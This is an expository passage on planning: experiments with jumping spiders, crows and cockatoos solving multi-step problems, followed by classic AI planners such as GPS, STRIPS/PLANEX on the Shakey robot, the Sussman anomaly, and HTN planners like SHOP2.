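The spiders on the island changed their approach only after it failed, but those on the tower usually chose the correct route without trying either one. Cross and colleagues therefore call *Portia* a "Popperian creature", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for an animal that tries out solutions internally before acting. They argue that it must use an internal representation, because it chooses a route it has never taken to prey it can no longer see.

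In other experiments, researchers found that *Portia* remembers details of its prey. After a shutter had hidden the prey for 90 seconds, fewer spiders attacked if the prey that reappeared was a different species or colour. Spiders were also less likely to finish a detour if they had seen one prey item at the start and found two near the end, or the reverse. Changes between three and four items, or between three and six, had no significant effect.

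These results and Hill's are good evidence that a jumping spider stores what its prey is and where it is, but weaker evidence that it stores how the parts of a route connect. Cross and Jackson thought the evidence for planning conflicted with Louise Barrett's suggestion that simple rules make up for *Portia*'s small brain. But the scanning rules could also explain how spiders chose between two visible walkways. They could even explain the causeway results, since a spider looking back from the prey would find an unbroken surface if the causeway was present and water if it wasn't.

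Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, point out that different mechanisms can produce the same flexible behaviour, and object to preferring the simpler explanation by default. Deciding between explanations requires a case where they predict different choices. One such test would use two routes with identical, unbroken rails, but with a gap in the upright pole of one. Tarsitano and Andrew's rules concern horizontal parts, so a spider following them would have no reason to prefer either route. A spider that traced the whole connection would choose the complete one.

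If spiders passed this test, they might still be following a broader rule, such as looking back along any continuous line. Tolman and Honzik's maze suggests a harder test. A spider would view three complete routes, A, B and C, with A and B sharing their last stretch. After it left the tower, the experimenters would make a gap in route A, either before the junction with B or on the shared stretch, and hide the rest of the apparatus. The comparison would use spiders that had looked most at A, then at B, and least at C. If they chose their next route only by how much they had looked at it, they would try B after either gap. If they remembered how the routes joined, they would try B after a gap before the junction but go straight to C after a gap on the shared stretch. The experiment would need many spiders, because a third of them give up even on a route that works.

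## Birds that solve problems in several steps

Some problems require several different acts, unlike a jumping spider's approach to prey, which mostly requires walking. Each act makes the next one possible, and only the last brings food. Researchers have set such problems for New Caledonian crows, which use sticks in the wild to get grubs out of holes, and for Goffin's cockatoos, parrots that explore objects with beak, tongue and feet. A bird that completes the sequence may have worked out what each step is for, or it may have combined habits it already had, or simply enjoy handling sticks and locks.

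### A stick to fetch a stick

Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows*, caught seven wild crows and put meat in a hole 15 cm deep. They left out a 5 cm stick, which was too short to reach the meat, and put an 18 cm stick behind the bars of a box 1.75 m from the hole. A second box held a stone, which was no use. A crow could not reach the long stick with its bill, so to get the meat it had to pull that stick out with the short one and carry it to the hole.

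All seven crows eventually did this, four of them on the first trial. The others first succeeded on their 5th, 19th and 23rd trials. Six of the seven first used the short stick to try for the long one rather than the meat. All seven probed the box with the long stick first, and only one ever probed the box with the stone. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the crows had reasoned by analogy: if a stick can fetch food, it can also fetch another stick.

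The experimenters then swapped the two sticks. The crows now had the long stick from the start and could have taken it directly to the meat, but all six that took part first pushed it into the box, usually only for a moment. None carried the short stick to the hole. Like the mice that ran to the edge of a missing wall, they kept a step that no longer achieved anything, although the crows soon abandoned it.

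### Habits joined together

Before the test, each crow had practised getting meat with the long stick and pulling that stick out of the box by an end that stuck out. It had also tried and failed to reach the meat with the short stick. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, objected that the crows might have chained these lessons together. Robert Epstein and colleagues had shown in 1984 that pigeons can do this. They taught the birds to push a box to a green spot and, separately, to climb on a fixed box and peck a key that looked like a banana. When the box stood away from the banana, the pigeons pushed it underneath, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned only one of the two skills never solved the problem.

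Practice might also have made the long stick attractive in itself, so that a crow would fetch it whether or not it was needed. The stone was a poor control for this because crows do not normally use stones to get food.

Wimpenny and colleagues left a short stick on a table and put food in one clear tube and longer tools in four others, all out of reach of a crow's beak. Depending on the depth of the food, a crow needed one, two or three tools. Three of the six captive crows had practised taking tools out of tubes with their beaks. All three used one tool to fetch another on their first trials that required it, and one, Betty, solved all nine of her problems that required two or three tools. The other three had seen only empty tool tubes, and at first they got no food on any problem that required more than one tool. One of them began to succeed after more than 20 trials, but another never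 did, even with 77 extra trials.

The difference counts against reasoning by analogy, because the unpractised crows knew that a stick could fetch food but did not conclude that it could fetch another stick. It fits chaining better, although practice may simply have taught the other crows to pay attention to the tubes. The worry about attractive tools was also justified, because in trials without any food, one practised crow, Uék, fetched tools every time and poked them into the empty food tube.

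In a second experiment, three crows first learned that a new wire-mesh frame could hold food and stones, without ever finding tools in it. One of them, Corbeau, had not taken part before, yet he used a stick to fetch a tool from the frame on his first trial that required it. This is hard to explain by chaining, but he was only one bird, and he may have learned something similar while playing with sticks and toys in his aviary.

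All three crows solved the three-tool problem on some trials. Between the first and second blocks of these trials, one crow's success rate rose from 30 to 69 per cent, another's from 70 to 100 and the third's from 40 to 62. When there was no food, the crows probed the food frame less often, though each still probed it at least once, and Uék often carried the tools to other parts of the aviary. So the crows fetched tools partly to get food and partly for some other reason.

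The further away the food was, the more often the crows went for a tool first. Two of the three chose longer tools than expected by chance, but many of the tools they chose were still too short. Wimpenny and colleagues suggested that a crow judges roughly whether its present tool will reach. If it is unsure, it tries the tool and looks for a longer one if that fails. On this account, getting a better tool becomes a subgoal when the first tool fails.

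One crow, Pierre, made a local repair to the sequence when a step was blocked. On two three-tool trials in the first experiment, he failed to pull out a tool with the short stick, left the room and came back with a twig. He used the twig to get the longest tool, and that tool to get the food.

### Stages out of sight

In these experiments the birds could see the food and tools as they worked, so a crow might have gone from one promising object to the next without keeping the whole sequence in mind. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) put each stage in a separate compartment of a wooden screen, and a crow could look into only one at a time. It inspected them all before the experimenter gave it a starting tool.

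In the stick problem, a crow started with a short stick. One tube held a stone and another held a long stick, and the crow had to pull out the stone and drop it onto a collapsing platform to release meat. In the stone problem, the crow started with a stone. It had to release a long stick from one platform, ignoring a stone on another, and then use the stick to get meat from a tube. To pass, a crow had to get at least 16 of 20 trials right, which would happen about once in 170 attempts if it had an even chance on each trial.

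| Problem | Crows tested | Crows that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stick problem | 14 | 11 |
| Stone problem | 14 | 4 |
| Both problems mixed with "shortcut" trials | 8 | 4 |
| The same tool in a tube and on a platform, starting with a stick | 3 | 3 |
| The same tool in a tube and on a platform, starting with a stone | 3 | 1 |

The stick problem is weaker evidence than its pass rate suggests. Four crows passed with no more than five errors, but most of the others needed more than 20 trials. The stone was also the right object to fetch every time, so a crow that preferred stones, or had learned to, would pass this problem and fail the stone problem, as at least seven birds did. Gruber and colleagues instead proposed that crows find it harder to plan while holding a stone, which they do not use as a tool in the wild.

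The mixed trials better control for the possibility that crows choose a tool simply because they like it. In a shortcut trial, a crow had to take its stone straight to the meat on the platform and leave two sticks alone. A crow that always preferred stones could succeed on at most two of the three kinds of trial, which is too few to pass. Four of the eight crows passed, two of them within 26 trials. These four must have considered where the food was as well as which tools were available.

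When both compartments held the same tool, a preference for one type of tool could not help a crow, but a simple learned rule of taking sticks to tubes could. The starting stick worked only on tubes, and only one of the three pieces of apparatus was a tube, so a crow following this rule could make the correct first move without considering the stone's later use. It would still need to remember where the tube was, and then to take the stone to the platform with the meat.

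None of the crows had used one tool to get another before these tests, but they had plenty of other training. In the last stage of that training, they learned to choose between tools in separate compartments and take the right one to an apparatus they could not see. They made about 31 errors on average before they passed. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* reports a related experiment in which crows chose an object after watching an experimenter set up the apparatus they would use later. Three of the four crows tested changed their choice to suit the apparatus, but five others had already failed the training. Results like these show what some trained crows can do, but provide little evidence of how common the ability is.

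### The box with five locks

Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013), in *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem*, built a box that required a different action at every step, whereas a crow that fetches two tools does much the same thing twice. A cashew nut lay behind a window held shut by a bar. A wheel blocked the bar, a bolt blocked the wheel, a screw blocked the bolt and a pin blocked the screw. A cockatoo had to remove the pin first and the bar last.

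Ten cockatoos took part after practising with the bar alone. Four faced all five locks at once without help, and one of them, Pipin, opened the box in his fifth session, after less than 100 minutes in total. Five more birds succeeded after the experimenters added the locks one at a time, let them watch a skilled bird, or both. Most birds first rattled the window or the bar and then explored the other locks. Once a bird had removed a lock, it later failed with that lock in only 7 of 32 cases.

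A simple theory of learning by reward does not easily explain how Pipin solved the box. If food strengthens whatever a bird has just done, the bird should learn to undo the bar first, then the wheel, and so on back to the pin. But when all five locks are in place, it has to start with the pin, which brings no food. Auersperg and colleagues suggested that removing a lock may itself be rewarding if the bird sees it as progress. A cockatoo could then solve the box one lock at a time without planning the whole sequence.

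This is a serious objection to calling Pipin's success planning, but the explanation still involves goals, because a bird can see removing a pin as progress only if it somehow connects doing so with the nut. An even simpler possibility is that cockatoos enjoy taking things apart. They sometimes kept handling a lock after removing it, and the experimenter had to take it away.

### Locks that hold nothing shut

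The six successful birds then faced altered boxes. If the wheel is missing, nothing holds the bar, so the pin, screw and bolt no longer matter. A bird that repeats the old sequence will still start with the pin, much as Huber's caterpillars tried to repeat stages that another caterpillar had already finished. A bird that simply likes removing locks also has no reason to skip the useless ones. A bird that goes straight to the bar is responding to what the steps achieve.

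Auersperg and colleagues recorded which lock each bird touched first. The table gives the results for the locks in their original order.

| Change to the box | Correct first lock | Chosen more often than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pin | No (37.5%, chance 20%) |
| Pin missing | Screw | Yes |
| Screw missing | Bolt | Yes |
| Bolt missing | Wheel | Yes |
| Wheel missing | Bar | Yes |
| Pin and bolt missing | Wheel | No (45%, chance 33%) |
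| Screw and wheel missing | Bar | Yes |
| Screw cut so that it blocked nothing | Bolt | No; the birds went to the bar |
| Wheel cut so that it blocked nothing | Bar | Yes |

The four tests with a single missing lock are the strongest. They rule out a fixed routine, because the correct lock was different in each test and each bird had only four trials of each kind. The birds also found the new starting point when the experimenters rearranged the locks. They did so when the pin or the screw was missing from the new arrangement, but not when the wheel or the bolt was.

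The tests with two missing locks or a disabled one are less convincing, because the birds succeeded only where the bar was the correct choice. Auersperg and colleagues suggested that the birds wrongly chose the bar after the screw was cut because they had first practised with the bar alone. That preference for the bar could also explain the two successes. Cutting the bolt would test this, because the wheel would then be the correct lock and a bird that preferred the bar would get it wrong.

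Three cockatoos also stopped taking some locks off completely. They lifted the bolt just far enough for the wheel to turn, and pushed the wheel out just far enough to free the bar. They therefore seem to have treated a step as done once the next lock could move, although birds might also gradually learn to use the least effort that still gets them the nut.

All these tests changed what the locks did but not the value of the nut, whereas outcome devaluation tests make the reward less desirable. The five locks also gave the birds only one way to reach the nut, so these tests cannot show what a bird does when it can't complete a step. *Challenges and advanced concepts for the assessment of learning and memory function* describes boxes that open in several ways, so an experimenter can block one solution and see whether the animal finds another.

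### What a planner would have to compute

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, defines planning as finding a new sequence of actions that achieves a goal. On his account, a success counts as planning only if it comes on the first trial and does not result from luck or extensive trial and error. Pipin's solution fails this test because he found it by exploring. Taylor's four first-trial successes are better candidates, although there is doubt about the birds' training.

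A planning program can search forward from the present situation or backward from the goal. Forward chaining works through what each possible action would lead to. Backward chaining finds what would achieve the goal, then what would make that possible, and so on until it reaches something the agent can do now. Backward chaining is similar to the means-ends analysis of early planning programs.

The three-tool problem in Wimpenny and colleagues' second experiment shows the difference between planning backward from the food and planning forward from the first tool. The food was 25 cm deep, a 7 cm stick lay on the table, and the frame held tools of 10, 15, 20 and 25 cm. A backward planner has only one option at each step. It needs the 25 cm tool to reach the food, the 20 cm tool to reach the 25 cm tool, and the stick to reach the 20 cm tool. A forward planner starts with the stick, which can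 fetch the 10, 15 or 20 cm tool. The 10 cm tool can then fetch two others, the 15 cm tool two and the 20 cm tool three. Only one of these seven ways of getting a second tool produces the 25 cm tool.

Even a forward search has few possibilities to consider. A crow that fetched tools at random, always using the newest, would find the shortest sequence in one of nine attempts on average (1/3 × 1/3). It could still reach the food later if it kept going, so the length of the tools the crows chose is more informative than whether they got the food. Shanahan thought that imagining a few steps of action might be enough for such tasks, since there are only a few obvious things to do with the apparatus.

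For the cockatoos' box, a backward planner starts at the window, finds what blocks it, then what blocks that, and stops at the first lock that is free. If the wheel is missing, it stops at the bar. It therefore passes the test without a special rule for missing locks, provided it can identify which locks still block something. A planner could store such facts as sentences and reason from them, or it could simulate the scene until the window opened. Seed, Clayton and colleagues describe both approaches in robotics in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*. The birds' choices do not show which approach is closer to their own.

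Shanahan proposed an experiment to find out whether animals search forwards or backwards. It would use tubes with caps that have holes of different shapes, and only an object of the matching shape would work in each hole. An experimenter could make forward search harder by giving a bird several usable objects, only one of which led towards the food. The experimenter could make backward search harder by putting food in several tubes, only one of which the bird could open with the objects available. Changing the caps and objects could make every trial a new problem, so a bird's results would no longer depend on a single first attempt. If neither change made much difference, the bird might be searching in both directions, or planning in outline first and filling in the actions later.

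Chappell and Hawes (2012), in *Biological and artificial cognition*, asked whether researchers fully understand the problems they set for animals and the information needed to solve them. They proposed modelling such problems with planning methods from artificial intelligence, and compared their models' results with those of orangutans that had faced the same kind of task. *Mechanical Problem Solving in Goffin's Cockatoos* (Baum, Rössler and colleagues, 2024) treats a cockatoo's behaviour at a lock box as the product of several processes, including how much it engages with the box. One of Wimpenny's crows may have failed because he avoided or ignored the tool tubes, a problem of attention that a planning program does not have.

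Programs also usually start with a list of possible actions, while a bird may have to discover the right action before it can fit it into a sequence. In an earlier experiment, Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Nothing in the apparatus was an obvious cue to bend the wire, and Shanahan argued that a crow could try far too many less obvious actions to search through them one by one. He hypothesised that many brain processes compete and combine at the same time, through a core of richly connected regions, until one combination takes control of behaviour. He had computer models of some parts of this process but not of the whole.

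## Early planning programs and subgoals that interfere

It is hard to tell whether a crow or a cockatoo plans backwards from its food, but a programmer can write a program that plans backwards from a goal. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the first version of their General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. They used it to explore how problem-solving works and to simulate how people solve problems. Programs of this kind revealed that an agent's work on one subgoal can undo another, even if no door is closed, no tool is missing and nothing else in the world changes.

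### Means-ends analysis

GPS uses means-ends analysis, which Newell and Simon traced back to Aristotle. In the lecture slides *Planning*, Spector quotes their example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and wants is one of distance, which a car reduces. But the car needs a new battery, which a repair shop has, and the parent needs a telephone to tell the shop about it. Each time, the parent finds a difference, chooses something that reduces it, and makes whatever is still missing the next subgoal.

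*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a version of GPS with three types of goal. A "transform" goal is to turn the present situation into the desired one. If the two differ, GPS sets a "reduce" goal for one of the differences and looks for an operator, or action, that affects it. It then sets an "apply" goal for that operator. If the operator's conditions do not hold, GPS makes meeting them its next goal, and the cycle starts again. GPS works on one goal at a time and moves either down to a new subgoal or back up to the goal above.

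Rapaport (2001), in *G.P.S. (continued)*, reproduces a GPS task from a 1971 textbook by James Slagle. A monkey is at one place in a room, a box is at a second, and there are bananas above a third. Like Epstein's pigeons, the monkey has to move the box and climb on it. It has four operators:

- It can walk to any place on the floor.
- It can push the box to any place if it is on the floor beside the box.
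- It can climb onto the box if it is beside the box.
- It can take the bananas if the box is under them and it is on the box.

The table follows the stack of goals from the top goal down to the one GPS is working on.

| Stack of goals | What GPS does |
|---|---|
| Have the bananas | Chooses "take the bananas", but the box is in the wrong place and the monkey is on the floor |
| Have the bananas → box under the bananas | Chooses "push the box", but the monkey is not beside it |
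| Have the bananas → box under the bananas → monkey beside the box | Applies "walk" |
| Have the bananas → box under the bananas | Applies "push the box" |
| Have the bananas → monkey on the box | Applies "climb" |
| Have the bananas | Applies "take the bananas" |

In the first row, GPS finds two unmet conditions. The programmer has ranked a difference in the box's place as harder to reduce than one in the monkey's, so GPS moves the box first. If it started with the monkey's place, the monkey would climb onto the box, get down to push it, and climb up again, taking six moves instead of four.

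The basic algorithm in Spector's slides is cruder and would do worse. It removes a condition from the stack as soon as it is true and never checks it again. With the conditions in the wrong order, it would apply "take the bananas" while the monkey was standing on the floor. The program's check would have been correct when it was made but out of date by the time the program acted. The *Ammophila* mother has the same weakness after her single inspection of the larder.

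### How subgoals save search

Suppose a planner has three choices at each move and the solution is 12 moves long. If it searches blindly, it faces 3^12 = 531,441 sequences of moves. If it can instead divide the problem into four independent subgoals of three moves each, each subgoal has 3^3 = 27 possible sequences. The planner then has to consider only about 4 × 27 = 108 sequences, nearly five thousand times fewer. In general, if a solution takes *n* moves with *b* choices per move, dividing it into *k* equal, independent subgoals reduces the search from *b*^*n* sequences to *k* × *b*^(*n*/*k*).

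The early programs needed such savings. In the version that Newell documented, each goal used 100 to 150 words of computer memory, and the working space was at most 16,000 words, so it could hold no more than 160 goals at a time, even with nothing else in it.

Imperfect subgoals can still greatly reduce the number of sequences the planner has to consider. If a detour means that each subgoal takes four moves instead of three, the planner considers 4 × 81 = 324 sequences and finds a solution of 16 moves. If it doesn't know the order of the subgoals, it can try all 24 orders, which takes at most 24 × 108 = 2,592 sequences. The number rises as more subgoals interfere with each other. If two interfere and the planner has to search for their six moves together, those moves alone give 3^6 = 729 sequences, and the total rises from 108 to 783. If all four interfere, the planner again has 531,441 sequences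 to consider.

The difficulty of standard test problems for planners depends heavily on how goals combine. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner showed that if the goal is a single fact, a simple blind search can solve many of these problems in time that grows only as a low power of the problem's size. Most of the problems have goals made up of several facts, so Lipovetzky and Geffner also used the search to divide the goal into subgoals and achieve them in sequence.

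### Three blocks that defeat a simple planner

The best-known case of interference is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who studied such failures in the early 1970s with a program called HACKER. Block C starts on top of block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. An agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

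An agent that finishes one subgoal before starting the other needs more moves than the problem requires, whichever it chooses first:

| Move | A on B first | B on C first | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to the table | |
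| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B | |

In the first attempt, A is on B after two moves, but B cannot go onto C with A on top of it. The agent has to take A off again, which undoes the subgoal it has just achieved. In the second attempt, B is on C after one move, but A is now at the bottom of a stack of three. To free A, the agent has to take B off C, which undoes that subgoal. Once it has put A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B back onto C.

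AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 10.8* explains that the problem seemed anomalous because the "noninterleaved" planners of the early 1970s could not solve it. Such a planner makes a complete plan for each subgoal and puts one plan after the other. In both attempts above, it would stop after the fourth move with only one of the two subgoals achieved. A planner that returns to a lost subgoal does solve the problem. The British computer scientist Tate (1975) noted that both HACKER and STRIPS, a planner for robots, could return to lost subgoals, but that STRIPS often produced longer plans than necessary as a result.

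The shortest plan interleaves the two subgoals. Dyer points out in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that its first and last moves belong to the plan for A on B, and the move between them belongs to the plan for B on C. The agent has to leave the first subgoal half finished, complete the second, and then return to the first. A stack of goals makes this difficult because the program finishes its current goal before returning to the others.

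According to Spector, HACKER started from the assumption that a planner can achieve several subgoals independently. It treated each failure as a bug, classified it, and patched the plan. In one type of bug, achieving a prerequisite of one subgoal undoes another subgoal at the same level. This happens in the first attempt, because B must be clear before it can move, and clearing it means taking A off B. The natural patch is to reverse the order, but then the same type of bug undoes the other subgoal. Tate (1974) concluded that STRIPS and HACKER could handle interference only if a suitable order avoided it or if they could achieve the lost subgoal again.

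### Independent, serializable and non-serializable subgoals

The American computer scientist Richard Korf distinguished three cases in 1987. Subgoals are independent if work on one makes no difference to the others, so an agent can achieve them in any order. They are serializable if there is at least one order in which the agent never has to undo a subgoal it has already achieved. They are non-serializable if every order forces it to undo something. All three cases can occur with a few blocks:

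| Start | Aim | Type | Shortest plan | One subgoal at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D on the table | A on B, C on D | Independent | 2 moves | 2 moves in either order |
| A, B and C on the table | A on B, B on C | Serializable | 2 moves | 2 moves with B on C first, 4 with A on B first |
| C on A, B on the table | A on B, B on C | Non-serializable | 3 moves | 7 moves with B on C first, 5 with A on B first |

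The second and third problems have the same goal, so the type depends on the starting position as well as the subgoals. The cockatoos' box was serializable because a bird never had to put back a lock it had removed.

The choice of subgoals also matters. Spector's statement of the anomaly includes a third subgoal, C on the table. A planner that works from the bottom of the tower upwards can then put C on the table, B on C and A on B, in three moves and without undoing anything. C is on the table in the finished tower anyway, but listing this as a subgoal makes the subgoals serializable. A planner given only the first two subgoals has to discover that it needs the third.

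Whether subgoals interfere also depends on how the planner builds plans. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a tutorial that draws on Korf's work, calls two subgoals "trivially serializable" for a type of plan if the planner can extend any such plan for one of them into a plan for both. The tutorial also relates this property to how firmly a planner commits to the details of a plan. A planner that can only add moves at the end cannot extend "C to the table, A onto B" without undoing its work. A planner that can also add moves in the middle can insert "B onto C" between those two moves, but it must keep track of how each new move affects the moves around it.

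### How Shakey watched its plans

STRIPS was the planner for Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. Shakey could push boxes with a bar and take television pictures, and it communicated with its computer by radio. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), two of its developers, later described its tasks as "quite simple by today's standards", but the tasks were hard enough to show what can go wrong between making a plan and carrying it out.

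*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how STRIPS adapts means-ends analysis to a robot. STRIPS models the world as a list of statements in logic. Each action has preconditions, an "add list" of statements it makes true and a "delete list" of statements it makes false. If STRIPS cannot prove the goal from the model, it looks for an action whose add list would help and makes that action's preconditions the next subgoal. For example, if the robot Shakey is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2, STRIPS chooses "push the box through the door", finds that Shakey must first be in room 2, and puts "go through the door" at the start of the plan.

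On a real floor, an action may fail or the model may be wrong. Making a new plan after every action would avoid many of these problems, but Fikes and colleagues considered it too costly. They instead wrote a second program, PLANEX, which follows the plan with the help of a triangle table. This table records what each action needs and where it comes from. For the box, it looks like this in simplified form:

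| Needed for | True from the start | Made true by going through the door | Made true by pushing the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Going through the door | Robot in room 1; door connects the rooms | | |
| 2. Pushing the box through the door | Box in room 2; door connects the rooms | Robot in room 2 | |
| 3. The goal | The object is a box | | Box in room 1 |

To check whether the robot can start from a certain row, PLANEX looks at that row and every row below it, leaving out whatever the remaining actions will make true. Fikes and colleagues called the facts that are left a kernel. The kernel for row 2 contains the facts that the robot and the object are in room 2 and that the object is a box, along with the fact about the door. It does not contain the fact that the box is in room 1, because the push will make that true.

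Before each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the goal back to the start of the plan and uses the first one that is true. If somebody has already brought the box to room 1, the goal's kernel is true and the robot stops. If the robot is already in room 2, it skips the first action and pushes the box. If it tried to go through the door and is still in room 1, only the kernel at the start of the plan is true, so it tries again. If no kernel is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

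The mud wasp in Smith's model also looks ahead first, but she checks only for her next stage's cue, while a kernel covers everything the rest of the plan needs. A wasp with a kernel for the finished bell would have noticed that her buried stem was too short.

### A closed door and a misplaced box

In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) worked through all three responses in one scenario. He expected the robot, Shakey, to handle it but did not report an actual run. Shakey has to bring three boxes together. Boxes 1 and 2 are in its own room and box 3 is in the next. The plan is to push box 1 to box 2, go into the next room, push box 3 back through the door, and push it to box 2. The robot's model contains three errors. Box 1 is actually beside box 2 already, an extra box is in the way, and the door to the next room is closed.

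The robot bumps into the extra box on its way to where the model places box 1. It backs off, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to its model. PLANEX repeats the action, and the robot goes round the obstacle but does not find box 1. It takes another picture and corrects box 1's position in the model. The model now shows boxes 1 and 2 side by side, so PLANEX skips the first push and sends the robot to the door.

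The door is closed, and no kernel is true any more. PLANEX then gives STRIPS every kernel as a possible goal, so the new plan only has to bring the robot back to some point in the old one. STRIPS finds a route through a third room that lets the robot reach box 3 and push it back to the first room. The robot then carries out the last push of the original plan. This is closer to local repair than to replanning, as Fikes called it, because part of the old plan is kept.

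The 1972 version of PLANEX can sometimes make such a change without calling STRIPS. It works with a general version of the plan, in which variables replace particular doors, rooms and boxes. If Shakey is going through a second room to a third and finds the door between them locked, PLANEX may be able to apply the same kind of action to different doors and send the robot through a fourth room instead.

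PLANEX has no separate test for actions that will never work. In Fikes's scenario, the second attempt to reach box 1 differs from the first because the collision has changed the model. If an action failed without changing the model, the same kernel would still be true and PLANEX would choose the same action again. The robot could keep trying forever to go through a door that looked open but always stuck, much as the test-operate-test-exit unit keeps hammering at a bent nail.

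Nilsson (1985) returned to this way of controlling a robot in *Triangle Tables*, which proposed an expanded form of the tables as a general programming language for robots that do several things at once.

### Failures that a planner can foresee

A closed door and tower-building steps in the wrong order both stop a plan from working, but they require different remedies. If Shakey's model shows a closed door as open, Shakey has to look at the door or try it to discover the error, and then find another way. In the tower problem, putting A on B deletes the fact that B is clear, which moving B requires. A planner can find this conflict in its description of its actions before it moves anything, and a perfect model of the world would not remove it.

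Trying again is also a good response to some blocked steps, but a poor one when subgoals interfere. A robot that has slipped in a doorway may get through on the second attempt. When two subgoals interfere, an agent that restores each one the same way as before may undo the other every time. *Problems with GPS*, a lecture note, lists among the program's weaknesses that a subgoal could undo a higher goal and send GPS into a loop.

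Monitoring a plan's execution can still correct some of the planner's mistakes. Fikes and colleagues noticed that STRIPS sometimes produced a plan in which one action exactly reversed the one before it, and that PLANEX skipped both. The five-move plan for the three blocks contains such a pair, because the agent puts A on B and then takes it off. All three blocks would be clear after the first move, so PLANEX could skip the pair, go straight to the last two moves, and finish in three. It would shorten the seven-move plan to the same three moves. But the planner would still have had to search for the longer plan first.

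Interference can also appear when a planner reuses an old plan. Fikes and colleagues gave the example of a plan that pushes one box to one place and a second box to another. If STRIPS replaces the boxes with variables and later uses both variables for the same box, the second push undoes the result of the first, even though the plan seems to put the box in both places at once. They solved this by adding a condition to the triangle table that keeps the first result only if the two boxes are different.

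An agent that has stacked the blocks in the wrong order can take them down again, but some mistakes cannot be undone. In his doctoral thesis, Tate (1975) gave the example of swapping the values in two computer registers, which are small stores that hold one value each. Suppose that the first register holds 5 and the second holds 8. Copying the second into the first achieves one subgoal, but both registers then hold 8 and the 5 is lost. Copying the first into the second loses the 8 instead. The solution is to copy one value into a spare register first, although this achieves neither subgoal. A program that discovers the conflict only after the first copy can no longer complete the swap.

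## Task-network planners and the repair of broken plans

GPS and STRIPS work out their subgoals from descriptions of single actions. Task-network planners start from human-written recipes, which list several ways to divide a large task into smaller ones. When its first choice is blocked, such a planner can try the next one on the list without having to work out an alternative, but it still has to decide how much of the old plan to keep.

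### Tasks, methods and actions

A hierarchical task network, or HTN, contains tasks at several levels. The lowest are primitive actions, which the agent can carry out directly. A method is a recipe for dividing a higher task into subtasks, which are the steps of that method. It may have conditions, and the same task can have several alternative methods. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) explains that an HTN planner starts with tasks to accomplish instead of a goal state, and divides them until only primitive actions are left.

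Suppose that a traveller with 50 euros in cash has to get to a hotel in another city. An employer pays for the flight or the train. The planner has these methods, in this order:

- Get to the hotel:
  1. fly: get to the airport, take the evening flight, get from the other airport to the hotel;
  2. go by rail: go to the station, take the train, walk to the hotel.
- Get to the airport:
  1. take a taxi for 40 euros;
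  2. take the bus for 5 euros.
- Get from the other airport to the hotel:
  1. take a taxi for 20 euros;
  2. take the hotel's free shuttle, if it is running.

The HTN planner SHOP plans tasks in the order the agent will perform them, according to *SHOP2* (2011), which describes SHOP's successor. For each task, SHOP2 uses the first method whose conditions hold in the current state (*An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, 2014).

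If the shuttle isn't running, a planner of this kind first chooses to fly and to take a taxi to the airport, which leaves the traveller 10 euros. It then finds that the traveller can't pay for the taxi at the other end, so it backtracks to its latest choice with an untried alternative and replaces the first taxi with the bus. That leaves 45 euros, which is enough for the second taxi. If there were no bus, the planner would backtrack further and choose the train.

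The planner works through this fallback order before the traveller leaves home. A traveller who followed the same list without planning ahead would get stuck at the other airport with 10 euros.

An HTN planner has no built-in test of whether a task is still necessary. It would plan a trip to the hotel for a traveller who is already there, unless its methods included one that applies at the hotel and has no subtasks. PLANEX, by contrast, stopped if somebody had already brought the box to the right room.

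SHOP also can't interleave the subtasks of different tasks. If it were given "put A on B" and "put B on C" as separate tasks, it would run into the Sussman anomaly. SHOP2 allows interleaving, but a method's conditions can then stop holding after SHOP2 has checked them. Suppose the traveller also has to buy a present for 15 euros. If SHOP2 checked that the traveller had the 40 euros needed for a taxi and then planned the purchase, only 35 euros would be left for the fare.

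*But It Was True When I Checked* (2026) describes how SHOP2 partly avoids this. After choosing a method, SHOP2 works only on that method's subtasks until it has planned a primitive action, so the condition still holds when the method begins. But if the first action is only to phone for the taxi, SHOP2 can plan the purchase next. It then has to check the ride's own conditions to detect that the traveller can no longer pay.

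### A question that no algorithm can always answer

In the travel example, the planner can try every combination of methods and report that none works. But Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) showed in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* that no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether a plan exists. A planner that searches systematically will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may search forever if none does.

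Whether a plan exists becomes undecidable when tasks can contain themselves and their subtasks can interleave. Methods, which break tasks into subtasks, then work like the rules of a grammar, with actions in place of words. Suppose two tasks each produce sequences from their own grammar, and the actions' conditions force the second task to copy the first task's sequence one action at a time. A plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same sequence, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars.

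If every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, the two tasks can't interleave in this way and the question becomes decidable, though it may take an impractically long time to answer. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that the question is also decidable if the planner may freely add tasks that no method calls for.

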